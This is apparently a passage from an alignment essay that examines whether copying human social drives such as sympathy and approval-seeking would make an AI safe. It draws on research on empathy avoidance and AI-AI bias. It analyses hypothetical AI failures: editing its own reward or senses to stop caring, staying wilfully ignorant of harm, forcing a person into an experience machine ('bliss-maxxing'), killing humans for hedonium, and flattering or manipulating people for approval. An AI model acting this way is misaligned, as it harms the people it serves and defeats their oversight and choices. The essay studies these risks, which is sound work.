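*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) is a first attempt to model the proposal mathematically, but it leaves out the question of triggers. Balogh reasons that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so he has a "mother" network teach a "child" network to care. In his simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, which is sometimes poisoned. The child network also has a task of its own, which competes with helping them. It learns to score each action from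 0 to 1 by how acceptable the consequences are for the other person. It may then pursue its own reward only among actions that score at least ½, or among the highest-scoring ones if none reaches ½.

The scores still worked after the mother was gone, even when the child's own task became more rewarding. In tests that included a second world, where the child had to avoid harmful words, networks with the full protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

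But the child is given a description of each situation that already includes whether someone needs something and how the action affects them, so it never has to work out who needs help. Each description falls into one of 27 types, and the same 27 scores work for two people or a hundred because the program is written to count all of them. Balogh leaves it to later work to have the network recover this description from differently worded requests. A real AI would have to do that and also recognise that a request came from someone who mattered.

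Hinton adds that a caring AI wouldn't want to remove its instinct, even if it could rewrite its own code. A mother may wish she could sleep through the crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows her baby would suffer. This argument is reasonable if the AI already cares about people, but an AI devoted to its successors would want to keep its instinct for the same reason.

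### Do today's models favour their own kind?

There is some evidence that chatbots favour AI-written text, though they are not brain-like AGIs and nobody has deliberately given them a drive to favour those who resemble them. In *AI–AI Bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two consumer products, two scientific papers or two films. A person had written the description of one item in each pair, and a language model had written the other. The models tended to choose the item that a model had described.

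Quality alone doesn't seem to explain why the models preferred AI-written descriptions. To check this, the researchers asked people to choose as well, and people preferred those descriptions less strongly than the models did. However, the human group was small, and people's taste might differ from models' for many reasons.

Text is predictable to a model when it resembles what the model would have written, and the model may favour such text without recognising who wrote it. Similarly, Anna may enjoy novels in her own dialect but be unwilling to take electric shocks for everyone who speaks it. Loyalty to AIs would involve wanting them to do well. These choices did not make any AI better or worse off, so it would be a mistake to call this preference loyalty.

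Researchers could test whether a model favors AI applicants for their writing style or their group membership by having it judge grant applications. They could polish a human applicant's prose with a chatbot and rewrite an AI applicant's proposal in clumsy human prose. A model that chose the polished application would be responding to style. If it chose whichever application was labeled "written by an AI", it would be responding to group membership. To show that it cared what happened to the applicant, the model would also have to give something up, for example by accepting a worse score on its own task to spare another AI a loss.

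A bias in taste can still do harm. If companies use language models to sort job applications, people who write their own letters may lose out to people who use a chatbot. Both groups are human, so this doesn't put AIs ahead of people. The risk would be more serious if an AI with such a bias also had a copied social drive that responds to similarity. It would then be rewarded for helping those who seemed like itself, and it might recognise them partly by their familiar prose.

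## How do people switch their empathy off?

An AI could have detectors that respond to every human being and still stop caring about one of them. People do this even with their friends. Anna likes Peter, but sometimes she hears him groan and keeps looking at her screen.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail. Anna may fail to sympathize with Peter because she isn't thinking about him at all. She may think about him without seeing him as a person, for example if he seems like an automaton to her. She may see him as an enemy, or as someone who hardly matters. Or she may believe he is doing well when he isn't.

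These can be innocent mistakes, but Byrnes thinks people also have a motive to make them. In his account, a friend's suffering is unpleasant to notice. Helping the friend brings relief, but so does anything that stops the brain from registering a friend in pain. We can compare Anna's options using the simplified formula for his circuit, reward = *g* × *f* × *a* × *p*, which gave her −0.24 when she noticed Peter's bad back:

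| What Anna does | What changes | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches a painkiller, which cheers him up a little | *p* rises from −0.6 to +0.1 | +0.04 |
| Thinks about lunch | *g* falls to 0 | 0 |
| Stops seeing him as a person | *g* falls to 0 | 0 |
| Comes to see him as an enemy | *f* falls from +0.8 to −0.8 | +0.24 |
| Comes to see him as unimportant | *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | −0.04 × 1.2, or about −0.05 |
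| Persuades herself that he feels all right | *p* rises from −0.6 to +0.1 | +0.04 |

The numbers are invented, but whatever numbers we choose, Anna gains as much from persuading herself that Peter feels better as from making him feel better. In this example, she gains even more from turning against him.

Byrnes argues that motivated reasoning leads people towards comfortable thoughts. Anna may find it more comfortable to think that Peter is fine or that he is her enemy, though she can't just decide to believe either.

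### Looking away

The simplest way to avoid sympathy is to avoid whatever would arouse it. In *Empathy Avoidance*, Shaw, Batson and a colleague (1994) proposed that people sometimes avoid feeling empathy because it would motivate them to help. *Empathy at the Gates* cites this research as evidence that people avoid empathy when helping would demand too much of them. This fits Batson's view of compassion, since people would have less need to avoid a feeling they could easily ignore.

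People also avoid empathy when nobody will ask them for help. In Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues' *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), online participants chose 40 times between two decks of cards, and after each choice they saw a photograph of a child refugee. One deck required them to write a sentence about the child's age and gender. The other required them to try to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about that. A timer made each task last at least ten seconds, so they couldn't save much time by choosing the easier one.

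Participants preferred to describe the child. They might have found age easier to write about than feelings, so in another study both decks asked for three words about an angry adult's emotion. The only difference was that one deck also asked participants to share the emotion, and they still tended to avoid that deck. The preference held across 11 studies with 1,204 participants.

Cameron and colleagues think people avoid empathy largely because it takes mental effort. They tested this by telling some participants that they were in the top 5% for empathy. According to Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us*, these participants no longer avoided the empathy deck in another 24 choices, and found empathy less taxing than before.

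If people switch off their empathy because it takes effort, Byrnes's explanation is incomplete. Cameron and colleagues argue that sharing even positive emotions can feel like work, whereas Byrnes's circuit should make a friendly stranger's happiness pleasant to notice. But praise may also have made people want to keep doing something they thought they did well.

Two later studies found little sign that effort explains people's choices. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy people rated sharing feelings as more effortful than describing a person (3.23 versus 2.35 on average), but these ratings did not predict which deck they chose. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* also found no clear link between people's choices and how effortful or unpleasant they found empathy. The samples were too small to rule out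 a moderate link. People might also find empathy tiring but avoid it for some other reason.

People who train in compassion report more positive feelings, but *Caring is Costly* found that people avoided compassion as well as empathy, and rated compassion as more taxing. They avoided it less when it was for someone close to them. In the final study, which used more detailed and immersive appeals for help, participants wanted to escape from compassion, but no more than they wanted to escape from staying detached.

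### Seeing less than a person

The best-known evidence on dehumanisation comes from brain scans that Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske reported in 2006, taken while people looked at members of different social groups. The medial prefrontal cortex usually becomes active when people look at other people, but not when they look at objects. According to *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, in these scans it didn't respond to homeless people or drug addicts, while the insula and amygdala became more active, as they do when people feel disgust.

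These results are consistent with participants seeing homeless people as less than human, but they don't establish it. Participants may have simply thought less about photographs they disliked, which would be closer to looking away. Insula activity is also weak evidence of disgust, since part of the insula responds when people share someone's pain.

Reviewers disagree about how well the finding has held up. *Differences in Explicit Stereotype Activation among Social Groups* says that other researchers have not replicated it. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* presents it as part of a broader pattern and mentions a related study, though not a replication, in which men with hostile sexist attitudes had a weaker response in the same region to sexualised images of women.

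Even if Harris and Fiske were right about how their participants saw homeless people, the scans don't show that anyone dehumanised them in order to feel better. The experiment with meat-eaters is more relevant to that claim, because the prospect of a meal gave them a reason to believe the animal had less of a mind.

Other people can also weaken a person's empathy. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, Polish participants lay in a scanner and read painful and painless stories about Poles and Arabs. Some of them also read long lists of hateful comments about Arabs. The researchers concluded that hate speech impairs the brain mechanisms people use to understand others' pain. These participants weren't trying to escape anyone's suffering, so empathy can weaken without the motive Byrnes describes.

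### Enemies and people who matter less

One game can be enough to change how people respond to a stranger's pain. In Singer, Seymour and colleagues' *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (2006), 16 men and 16 women played for money with two strangers, who were actors. A participant could send another player ten points, and that player could then send back up to ten. The experimenters tripled the points sent in each direction. One actor returned a lot and the other returned little.

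The actors then sat on either side of the scanner and received electric shocks to the hand. Coloured arrows showed the participant who was about to be hurt. Both men and women showed activity in the front part of the insula when the fair player was in pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the women's response was only slightly smaller, but the men showed no increase in that region. Instead, the men showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, especially if they said they wanted revenge.

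Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between men and women needs a larger test, and that men may respond more to physical punishment than to other kinds. When they searched for activity in regions chosen in advance, they used a lenient threshold that didn't correct for the number of places they checked.

The men already had a reason to dislike the unfair player before he received a shock, so this experiment doesn't show that people turn sufferers into enemies to escape sympathy. Jie, Luo and colleagues (2019) found in *Self-Interest Induces Counter-Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* that self-interest can be enough to reverse people's reactions. Participants' responses matched another player's emotional expressions when the participants were only observing, but were the opposite when they were taking part themselves. But this was a conflict over money, not an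 attempt to avoid someone's pain.

Byrnes suggests in a comment that people have some control over whom they see as an enemy, because they can focus on different things about the same person. For example, when Peter's back is hurting, Anna might remember on a bad day that he once took credit for her work. The grievance may be real, but remembering it then would be a convenient way to avoid feeling for him.

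There is less evidence about whether people come to see a sufferer as unimportant because his suffering bothers them. The closest evidence may be James Konow's experiment on fairness, which Spiekermann describes in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013). Participants worked in pairs, each putting ten letters in envelopes. Konow credited one partner with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and made clear that the difference was arbitrary. The partner with the higher rate then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average.

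Later, the same people divided money between two strangers with the same unequal rates. They gave more to the stranger with the higher rate, even though they had nothing to gain. People who hadn't first divided money for themselves gave both strangers equal shares. So some participants seem to have persuaded themselves that a lower rate meant a weaker claim to the money, although they may just have identified with the stranger in their former position.

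### Choosing not to know

It is easier to believe that somebody is fine if you don't check. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied this with a game in which one person chose how much money he and a stranger would receive. There were two versions:

| Choice | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
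| B | $5 for each | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

When people knew they were playing Version 1, 74% chose B and gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other participants knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could find out for free which one they were playing by clicking a button.

Spiekermann reports that 44% didn't click. Of these, 86% chose A, accepting an even chance that the stranger would get only a dollar. Among those who clicked and found they were playing Version 1, only 25% chose A. Those who clicked may have been more generous to begin with, so the others might not have behaved the same way if they had looked.

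Anyone who cared about the stranger had a good reason to click. Half the time, they would have learned that A was better for both themselves and the stranger. People who didn't click could take $6 without knowing whether they had hurt the stranger.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis led by Linh Vu, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. On average, 40% of participants avoided information about how their choices affected others. Participants made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when the experimenters provided it.

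The explanation is less certain. Vu and her colleagues found evidence that people want an excuse that lets them be selfish and still think well of themselves. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible mechanisms: people may expect less damage to their reputation, think different social norms apply, or expect to feel less guilty. Only the last is close to Byrnes's idea that people are escaping an unpleasant feeling about someone else.

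Spiekermann offers another reading: some people sincerely think fairness demands less of them when they don't know the consequences. Their concern for fairness would be real, but that belief would still give them a reason to stay ignorant. An AI that learned never to *knowingly* harm people could have the same reason to avoid learning the consequences of its actions.

Fear of blame can make people more inclined to stay ignorant of others' problems. The blogger Jai coined the joking term "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" for the way people blame anyone who gets involved with a problem and doesn't solve it, even if she helped. Byrnes argues that this happens because we learn how caring someone is by watching her deal with a person in need. If Anna asks about Peter's back and then leaves on time, she may seem colder than a colleague who never noticed he was in pain.

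Vu suggests putting less moral pressure on people and making the ethical choice the default. She says researchers still need to test whether less moralising would reduce wilful ignorance.

### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy seem to be a different case. About 1% of people have high levels of psychopathic traits, according to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, and they often appear indifferent to what others feel. If Peter's pain doesn't bother them, they have no need to escape from it.

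But people who seem indifferent may still be able to empathise. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a 2013 study in which Harma Meffert and colleagues showed people video clips of hands being hurt. When participants simply watched, the adults with psychopathy showed less overlap between their brain activity and their response to their own pain than the comparison group did. When the researchers asked them to imagine what the person in the clip felt, the two groups showed similar overlap.

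This suggests they are capable of affective empathy but don't use it spontaneously. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a similar pattern in cognitive empathy. People with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks where they're told to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks where they aren't.

The conclusion from the scans is somewhat speculative. Participants might have responded to the instruction by imagining their own hand being hurt, without feeling anything for the person in the clip. Even if they shared the pain, nobody tested whether they wanted to relieve it, and a torturer could also imagine pain on request. So if an AI responded like this when a researcher told it to, that would not show that it cared about people at other times.

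### Turning empathy up

People who switch their empathy off for one reason may switch it back on for another. Jamil Zaki, in *Empathy* (2014), argues that people avoid empathy because suffering is unpleasant, helping can mean giving something up, and concern gets in the way of competition. They also seek it out because it can bring pleasure, closeness to others and a good reputation. They act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter, what to attend to and how to interpret what they see.

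*When does empathy feel good* (2021) points out that visiting a frightened friend in hospital may be upsetting but also bring the two friends closer. In Cameron's experiment, praise was enough to stop people avoiding empathy, which is some evidence that they can become more willing to empathise. People's greater willingness to feel compassion for those close to them also fits Zaki's view.

These studies mostly measured which task people chose, not how much they later helped. Telling people to imagine someone's feelings has often failed to make them more generous, so a person who chooses the empathy deck more often might not give Peter any more help.

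Byrnes thinks the main puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it. Anxiety can also force their attention back to something they would rather ignore, and love and a general interest in other people may keep it there. An AI whose designers copied sympathy but left out these other drives might therefore be more likely than a person to look away from suffering.

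People also can't prevent all of their empathic reactions. Zaki cites research in which people unknowingly began to copy another person's facial expression within a fraction of a second. Anna can decide to stay out of Peter's office, but if she sees his face, she may wince before she can decide how to react. An AI might be able to prevent even these immediate reactions.

### Could designers remove the incentive to look away?

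People switch their empathy off indirectly, through distraction and self-deception. Anna can't delete her memory of Peter groaning or alter her hypothalamus to change how much he matters to her. A capable AI might be able to do so directly, by filtering its own camera feed, retraining the detector that recognises people or changing a number in its reward function.

Fixing *f* above zero would close only the route through enmity. The other routes are more difficult to close.

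One option is to reward the AI for paying attention to people, say with +0.3 whenever it attends to somebody. Attending to Peter in pain then gives it −0.24 + 0.3 = +0.06, which is better than the zero it would get by ignoring him. But if his pain became as bad as possible, with *p* at −1, attending to him would give it −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so it would ignore him when he most needed help. Raising the bonus to 0.5 would fix that, but the AI would still get much more reward from attending to someone cheerful.

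Another option is to base the reward on what the AI last learned about Peter, whether or not it is thinking about him. Going to the canteen would no longer help, but the AI would have a reason not to find out how he was. Designers could make it assume that he is in pain until it checks. That would give it a reason to check, but also a reason to keep everyone under constant surveillance.

Designers might instead try to give the AI compassion without personal distress. *Distress and empathy* (1987) reviews evidence that the two are distinct. An AI with only compassion would have less to escape from, but people avoid compassion too, so this might not be enough.

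A desire for Peter's welfare could protect against all five routes. If the AI wants Peter to recover, and not just to stop noticing that he is ill, switching off its camera is a bad plan because he will still be ill. This protection works only if the AI judges the plan by what it wants before the change. Byrnes also thinks that desires last only if they keep matching a real pattern in the rewards, so an AI that found an easy escape early in training might never acquire the desire, or might lose it.

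Yoshida and Man's simulated agents could provide an easy test. Their Possessor shared its food because half of the Partner's drive counted as its own. If it could change that fraction to zero, it would get the same reward immediately without giving up any food. An agent that learned only from reward would presumably discover this and let the Partner starve. Researchers could then see whether an agent that had first learned to plan for the Partner's survival would leave the fraction unchanged.

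## Does feeling for others lead to doing what is good for them?

Even if designers solve these problems, so that their AI recognises people, regards them as friends and doesn't look away when they suffer, it could still harm them. A father who can't bear his daughter's crying may take her home from the dentist with her bad tooth untreated. He has plenty of sympathy, but it responds to her distress that afternoon rather than to the months of pain the tooth will cause.

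The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feelings like the father's are a poor guide to doing good. By "empathy" he means affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He says we tend to feel it for people who are attractive or who resemble us, and that it doesn't reflect how many people need help.

He cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's observation about Natalee Holloway, who disappeared on holiday in Aruba in 2005. American networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the crisis in Darfur, which killed at least tens of thousands of people. Empathy may not explain all of the difference, because editors also favor mysteries.

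People find it particularly hard to feel empathy over harm that was prevented. To put invented numbers on one of Bloom's examples, suppose a vaccine saves 50 children a year and kills one girl. Her parents appear on the news, but nobody, including the parents of the 50, knows which children would have died without the vaccine. If pity for the girl's family ends the programme, 49 more children will die each year.

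Bloom thinks something similar happened in Massachusetts, which ended its temporary release scheme for prisoners after one of them, Willie Horton, committed a rape while he was out. According to Bloom, analyses at the time suggested that the scheme had reduced rapes and murders.

Other people can also exploit empathy. Bloom repeats the journalist Linda Polman's account of warlords in Sierra Leone who took a cut of the aid money. They said they chopped off children's limbs because aid agencies only came when there was an atrocity. More generally, Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* that if I care how you feel, you can influence me by feeling distressed or pretending to. An AI that gave the most help to whoever seemed most miserable would encourage people to seem miserable.

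### The sick child on the waiting list

Batson spent decades arguing that compassion is sincere, but he also found that it can lead people to act unfairly. In 1995 he and his colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a child with a fatal illness. A treatment could ease her pain but not save her, and she would probably die before she reached the top of the waiting list. Participants could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or were in greater need.

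According to Bloom, most people who only heard the story left the list unchanged. When the researchers asked people to imagine how Sheri felt, most moved her up the list.

In a companion experiment, participants assigned tasks to other people, and those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. Afterwards they agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. So empathy hadn't changed their minds about what was right, but concern for one person led them to act against their own judgement.

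The experiment also gives Batson evidence against the alternative view that compassionate people help in order to uphold a moral principle, because here compassion led them to break one.

The waiting-list experiment doesn't show that empathy must be unfair. Participants imagined only Sheri's feelings, and they might have left the list unchanged if they had also imagined the feelings of the next child on it. The experiment also relied on a kind of imagination exercise that has since proved unreliable, so it is worth repeating with a large sample in which some participants hear from two children.

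### One victim or many

Bloom's claim that empathy is insensitive to the number of people in need has some support from research on the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to many anonymous ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave more to a charity after reading about a hungry girl in Mali than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

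Bloom says many experiments show something like this, but the evidence has weakened since his talk. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 research with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and found no such effect. An earlier meta-analysis had found only a small average effect.

Even if people don't favour a single victim, their empathy could still fail to grow with the number of victims. If Anna feels about as sad about a flood that killed a thousand people as about one that killed ten thousand, her sadness won't help her decide where to send her money. Empathy also seems to depend on how a disaster unfolds. Small (2010) observes that chronic destitution appears to move people less than sudden devastation does, although a child can starve just as badly in a year without a disaster.

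This may be partly due to a limit on human attention, since people can't imagine the feelings of more than one or two others at a time. An AI might not have that limit. If it could keep track of a million people and add up its rewards for all of them, it would distinguish a thousand deaths from ten thousand.

### Can reason steer empathy?

Bloom writes in *Against Empathy* that he favours compassion and kindness, and he grants that empathy can do good by making us care more about other people. He also agrees with David Hume that reasoning can't move anyone to act without some emotion. But he thinks compassion can motivate us without our having to share anyone's pain. Unlike empathy, he says, it can extend to people who haven't been born yet. In an essay excerpted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Quoted*, he associates goodness with "distanced feelings of compassion and kindness", together with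 intelligence, self-control and a sense of justice.

In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2017), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that compassion is less biased than empathy. They point out that we also feel more compassion for people we know, for suffering that is close in time, and for one identifiable person rather than a crowd. They think this is because compassion gets its motivating force from empathy. If so, people who got rid of empathy might stop caring about others, and even about their own futures.

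Persson and Savulescu recommend disciplining empathy. Anna can't help imagining the pain she will feel at the dentist's this afternoon, but she hardly thinks about the pain she might feel next year. She can work out that next year's pain will be just as real when it comes, so she can deliberately imagine it and make herself book the check-up. Similarly, after an earthquake, she could imagine what one stranger is going through and remind herself that every other victim's suffering is as bad. Persson and Savulescu expect this to increase her concern, though not by as much as it should.

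They are right that compassion has its own biases. Their claim that compassion depends on empathy is less convincing, because they accept that people who have never felt pain can't empathise with someone in pain, but those people still care when others are injured.

Another result from the 2007 study is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extend empathy by reasoning. People who were told about the identifiable-victim effect gave less to the girl but no more to the anonymous millions, so reasoning seems to have made them more even-handed only by making them less generous. This result comes from the same research that failed to replicate, though, so we shouldn't rely on it.

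People who do a great deal for strangers may use both empathy and reasoning. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared people who had donated an organ to a stranger with effective altruists, who use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Replying to Bloom in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, Peterson similarly regards empathy as a virtue with an important role in moral life, though he admits that it sometimes makes people partial and unfair.

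Bloom disagrees with his critics less than his title suggests. Persson and Savulescu quote a passage in which he imagines genetically engineering a child. He would be wary of removing the child's empathy, and would instead make sure that "rational deliberation" could shape, direct and override it. An AI's designers really would be choosing a mind's motives in advance, and Bloom and his critics would give them much the same advice about empathy.

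But deliberation can only correct a drive according to some idea of what the drive is for. An AI can reason that it should count distant people as much as near ones, and next year as much as today. If it only wants them to feel good, it will then pursue that goal more consistently, which may be much worse than the narrow focus of empathy that Bloom compares to a spotlight.

### The experience machine

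The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He asked whether you would plug in for life. Many people say they wouldn't, because they want to write a novel and not just feel as though they had.

Now suppose that Peter has declined and that a powerful AI, with Sympathy Reward and no other social drive, is deciding what to do about him. It regards him as a friend and pays him full attention, so its reward depends only on *p*, how displeased or pleased he seems. If he has 10,000 days to live, the totals might look like this, with invented numbers:

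| What the AI does | *p* on the first day | *p* on each later day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | +0.2 | +0.2 | 2,000 |
| Cures his back | +0.4 | +0.4 | 4,000 |
| Forces him into the machine | −1 | +1 | 9,998 |

Forcing him into the machine wins easily. This follows from a few features of the drive:

1. The reward depends on how Peter seems to feel. Nothing in it represents what he has chosen.
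2. His refusal therefore counts only through the displeasure it causes. He has one terrible day, and then the machine can make him forget that he ever objected.
3. An AI that can plan will compare that one day with the 9,999 that follow.
4. A weak AI would also have to consider Peter's friends and the police, who might turn off the machine or the AI. A sufficiently powerful one wouldn't.

The AI may have no dislike for Peter and may know that he would rather have a bad back and a real life, but knowing this gives it no reason to do as he wishes.

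In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this behaviour "bliss-maxxing". He thinks the AI might go further and kill everyone, since humans are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. It might then fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical material that would do nothing but feel good.

Hedonists can reply that the machine would be good for Peter, because they think that how well a person's life goes depends only on how much pleasure and pain it contains. They can say that people refuse the machine because they distrust the technology or would miss their families, and that neither concern would trouble them once they were inside. But we would need to be very sure of hedonism before letting an AI act on it, because if the AI were wrong, Peter would be too happy to complain and it would not learn of its mistake from him.

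A better response is that an AI with Sympathy Reward might learn to want particular things for people rather than pleasure as such. Anna learned to want things for Peter, such as a successful operation, because thinking about them was rewarding. An AI that grew up around people leading ordinary lives might similarly learn to want them to recover from illnesses and get on with their friends. It might then see the machine as a threat to what it wanted, much as a person who loves her work may avoid heroin because she expects it to make her stop caring about her work.

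This could happen, but we can't count on it if desires last only while the rewards support them. If the AI once tried the machine on somebody, or even imagined vividly enough how happy that person would be, it would get far more reward than it ever had from a successful operation. It might then lose its fondness for ordinary lives.

### Why people don't do this to their friends

In three experiments with imaginary cases, researchers asked participants to weigh a person's suffering against the length of that person's life. Those who felt more empathy for an accident victim in pain were more inclined to let the victim die. Participants were also more willing to end a friend's life than a stranger's. These results suggest that empathy makes people give more weight to how others feel than to how long they live, though letting someone die can be what that person would want.

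In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says sympathy gives us some reason to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to step in when someone is struggling with a task that gives their life meaning. Sympathy can also make us project our own tastes onto others. If Anna loves surprise parties, she may throw one for Peter, who dreads them.

Yet hardly anyone would push a friend into an experience machine. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which he thinks usually outweighs sympathy. People disapprove of someone who drugs their friends, so they come to take pride in respecting others' wishes.

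That can't be the only reason. Human sympathy also competes with tiredness, other friends and the wish to go home. And nobody has ever had an experience machine, so we don't know whether people would use one on a miserable relative if it were easy and legal.

Lobotomy, one of Byrnes's examples, is the nearest thing to a test of whether feeling for others leads to doing what is good for them. For some years, doctors cut connections in the brains of mentally ill patients, some of whom had never agreed to it. Relatives often hoped the operation would end the patients' distress. The wish for approval did little to restrain the doctors, because many of their colleagues admired the operation and one of its inventors won a Nobel Prize.

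### How much sympathy would be safe?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist reasons that an AI with an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would force happiness on everybody, and that one with an extremely weak Sympathy Reward would behave as if it had none. The optimist concludes that there should be a range of strengths in between at which sympathy has an important effect without overwhelming the AI's other motives. The pessimist mostly accepts this, but replies that it doesn't help much unless somebody knows the right setting. The optimist calls that "an open question".

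The argument is weaker than it sounds. It shows that the AI's behaviour must change somewhere between the two extremes, but not that it becomes helpful before it becomes dangerous. We can see this by adding an aversion to overriding people's choices. Let *s* be the strength of the AI's sympathy. The AI will take an action if

*s* × (gain in the person's pleasure) > cost of the action to the AI

Suppose fetching a painkiller raises Peter's pleasure by 0.2, and the AI counts the effort as a loss of 0.02. It will fetch the painkiller only if *s* is above 0.1. Forcing him into the machine raises his pleasure by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1, but the AI dislikes overriding him and counts that as a loss of 0.3. It will force him only if *s* is above 0.5. If the strength *s* is between 0.1 and 0.5, the AI will help Peter and leave him free, as the optimist hoped.

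Now suppose someone invents a machine that gives ten times as much pleasure as the old one. The gain is now 9.6, so the AI will use force if *s* is above about 0.03. That is too low for it to fetch a painkiller, so any *s* high enough to make it help also makes it use force. An AI that was safe with the old machine is now dangerous, even though nothing inside it has changed.

Designers could prevent this by putting a ceiling on how much pleasure counts, and the human brain may well have one. A ceiling of 1 would keep the safe range where it was. Designers would still have to find that range, and the human example may not show them where it is. People's sympathy is moderate enough for a world in which they can usually do no more for a friend than fetch a painkiller or listen. Byrnes's pessimist suspects that even human societies are drifting slowly towards bliss at the expense of everything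 else. The optimist replies that an AI in sole control of the world could foresee such a drift and avoid it, whereas human culture changes with little planning.

Designers could also forbid the AI to override a person's choice, no matter how much pleasure doing so would produce. That would protect Peter as long as he kept refusing the machine. But the AI would still get more reward if he agreed to the machine than if it cured his back, so it would have a strong reason to persuade him.

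## Does wanting approval lead to helping people or to manipulating them?

An AI with a strong reason to talk Peter into the experience machine might not try if it also wanted Peter to think well of it. According to Byrnes, the wish for approval stops people from drugging their unhappy friends. But the same wish leads people to flatter their bosses and cover up their mistakes. An AI that copied it might respect Peter's decision, or it might manipulate him until he approved of anything it did.

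### From praise to pride

Byrnes traces several familiar motives to Approval Reward, the pleasure people get when someone who matters seems pleased with them.

The most direct effect of wanting approval is the wish for credit. When Anna brings Peter a cushion and his face brightens, she finds it rewarding that he is pleased with her, so she starts looking for other things he would like. At its best, this is a good desire to help, but Byrnes thinks that at its worst it makes people feign ignorance of problems, compete for credit and sugar-coat bad news. If Anna loses a file that Peter needs, she can avoid his annoyance by recovering it or by blaming the software.

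People also want others to like and admire them in general. Some writers think this wish for prestige explains everything people do for approval. Suppose Anna tells Peter that his sick pay has arrived. According to the prestige theory, she enjoys this because he will admire her a little more from now on. Byrnes thinks she enjoys his happiness as she tells him, and that any later admiration is a bonus. He calls the dispute minor because both theories predict much the same behaviour in people. The difference could matter more in an AI, since one that wanted to build up admiration would have a reason to plan for it years ahead.

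Wanting approval also makes people follow the norms of those they look up to. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Those norms could favor honesty, ruthlessness or skateboarding skill, so the desire for approval doesn't by itself give people decent values. An AI that copied this desire would pick up the values of whoever it admired.

Byrnes thinks the wish for approval also explains why people punish those who break norms. If Anna's friends prize honesty, she can show that she values it too by criticising a liar. A reader pointed out that this works only if people already see such criticism as a sign of honesty, so the wish for approval might keep the practice going but couldn't have started it. Byrnes replied that the practice could start with ordinary conflicts. For example, a girl who wants pizza for dinner gets angry with her sister for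 demanding sushi. Everyone learns that people get angry about things they consider bad, and can then use anger to show what they value. An AI without hostile drives could learn this by watching people, and might treat a rule-breaker harshly to impress someone who liked the rule.

In Byrnes's theory, both faces and thoughts can trigger the approval reward, so Anna gets a faint version of it just by imagining that a friend is impressed. He thinks people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day and mostly without noticing, and that we call the result pride. His evidence comes largely from introspection. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it immediately, and he thinks this is because he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

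If he is right, approval even affects which desires Anna thinks of as her own. Suppose she likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will tend to think that she really wants to walk and that reading is a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. Byrnes expects this to determine what she uses her willpower for, and which desires she would get rid of if she could. An AI might be able to get rid of desires by editing itself, so the people it admired could shape its mind much more thoroughly than Anna's friends shape hers.

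### Is approval a reward in itself?

Brain scans give some support to the idea that approval is rewarding. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008) reports that gaining money and gaining a good reputation activated overlapping parts of the striatum in 19 people. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* reports that how one part of the striatum responds to gains in a person's own reputation, compared with gains in other people's, predicts how that person uses social media. According to the review *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a good reputation did not activate the striatum in people diagnosed with autism. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that many autistic people want admiration less, although the review attributes the result to a lower sensitivity to social rewards in general.

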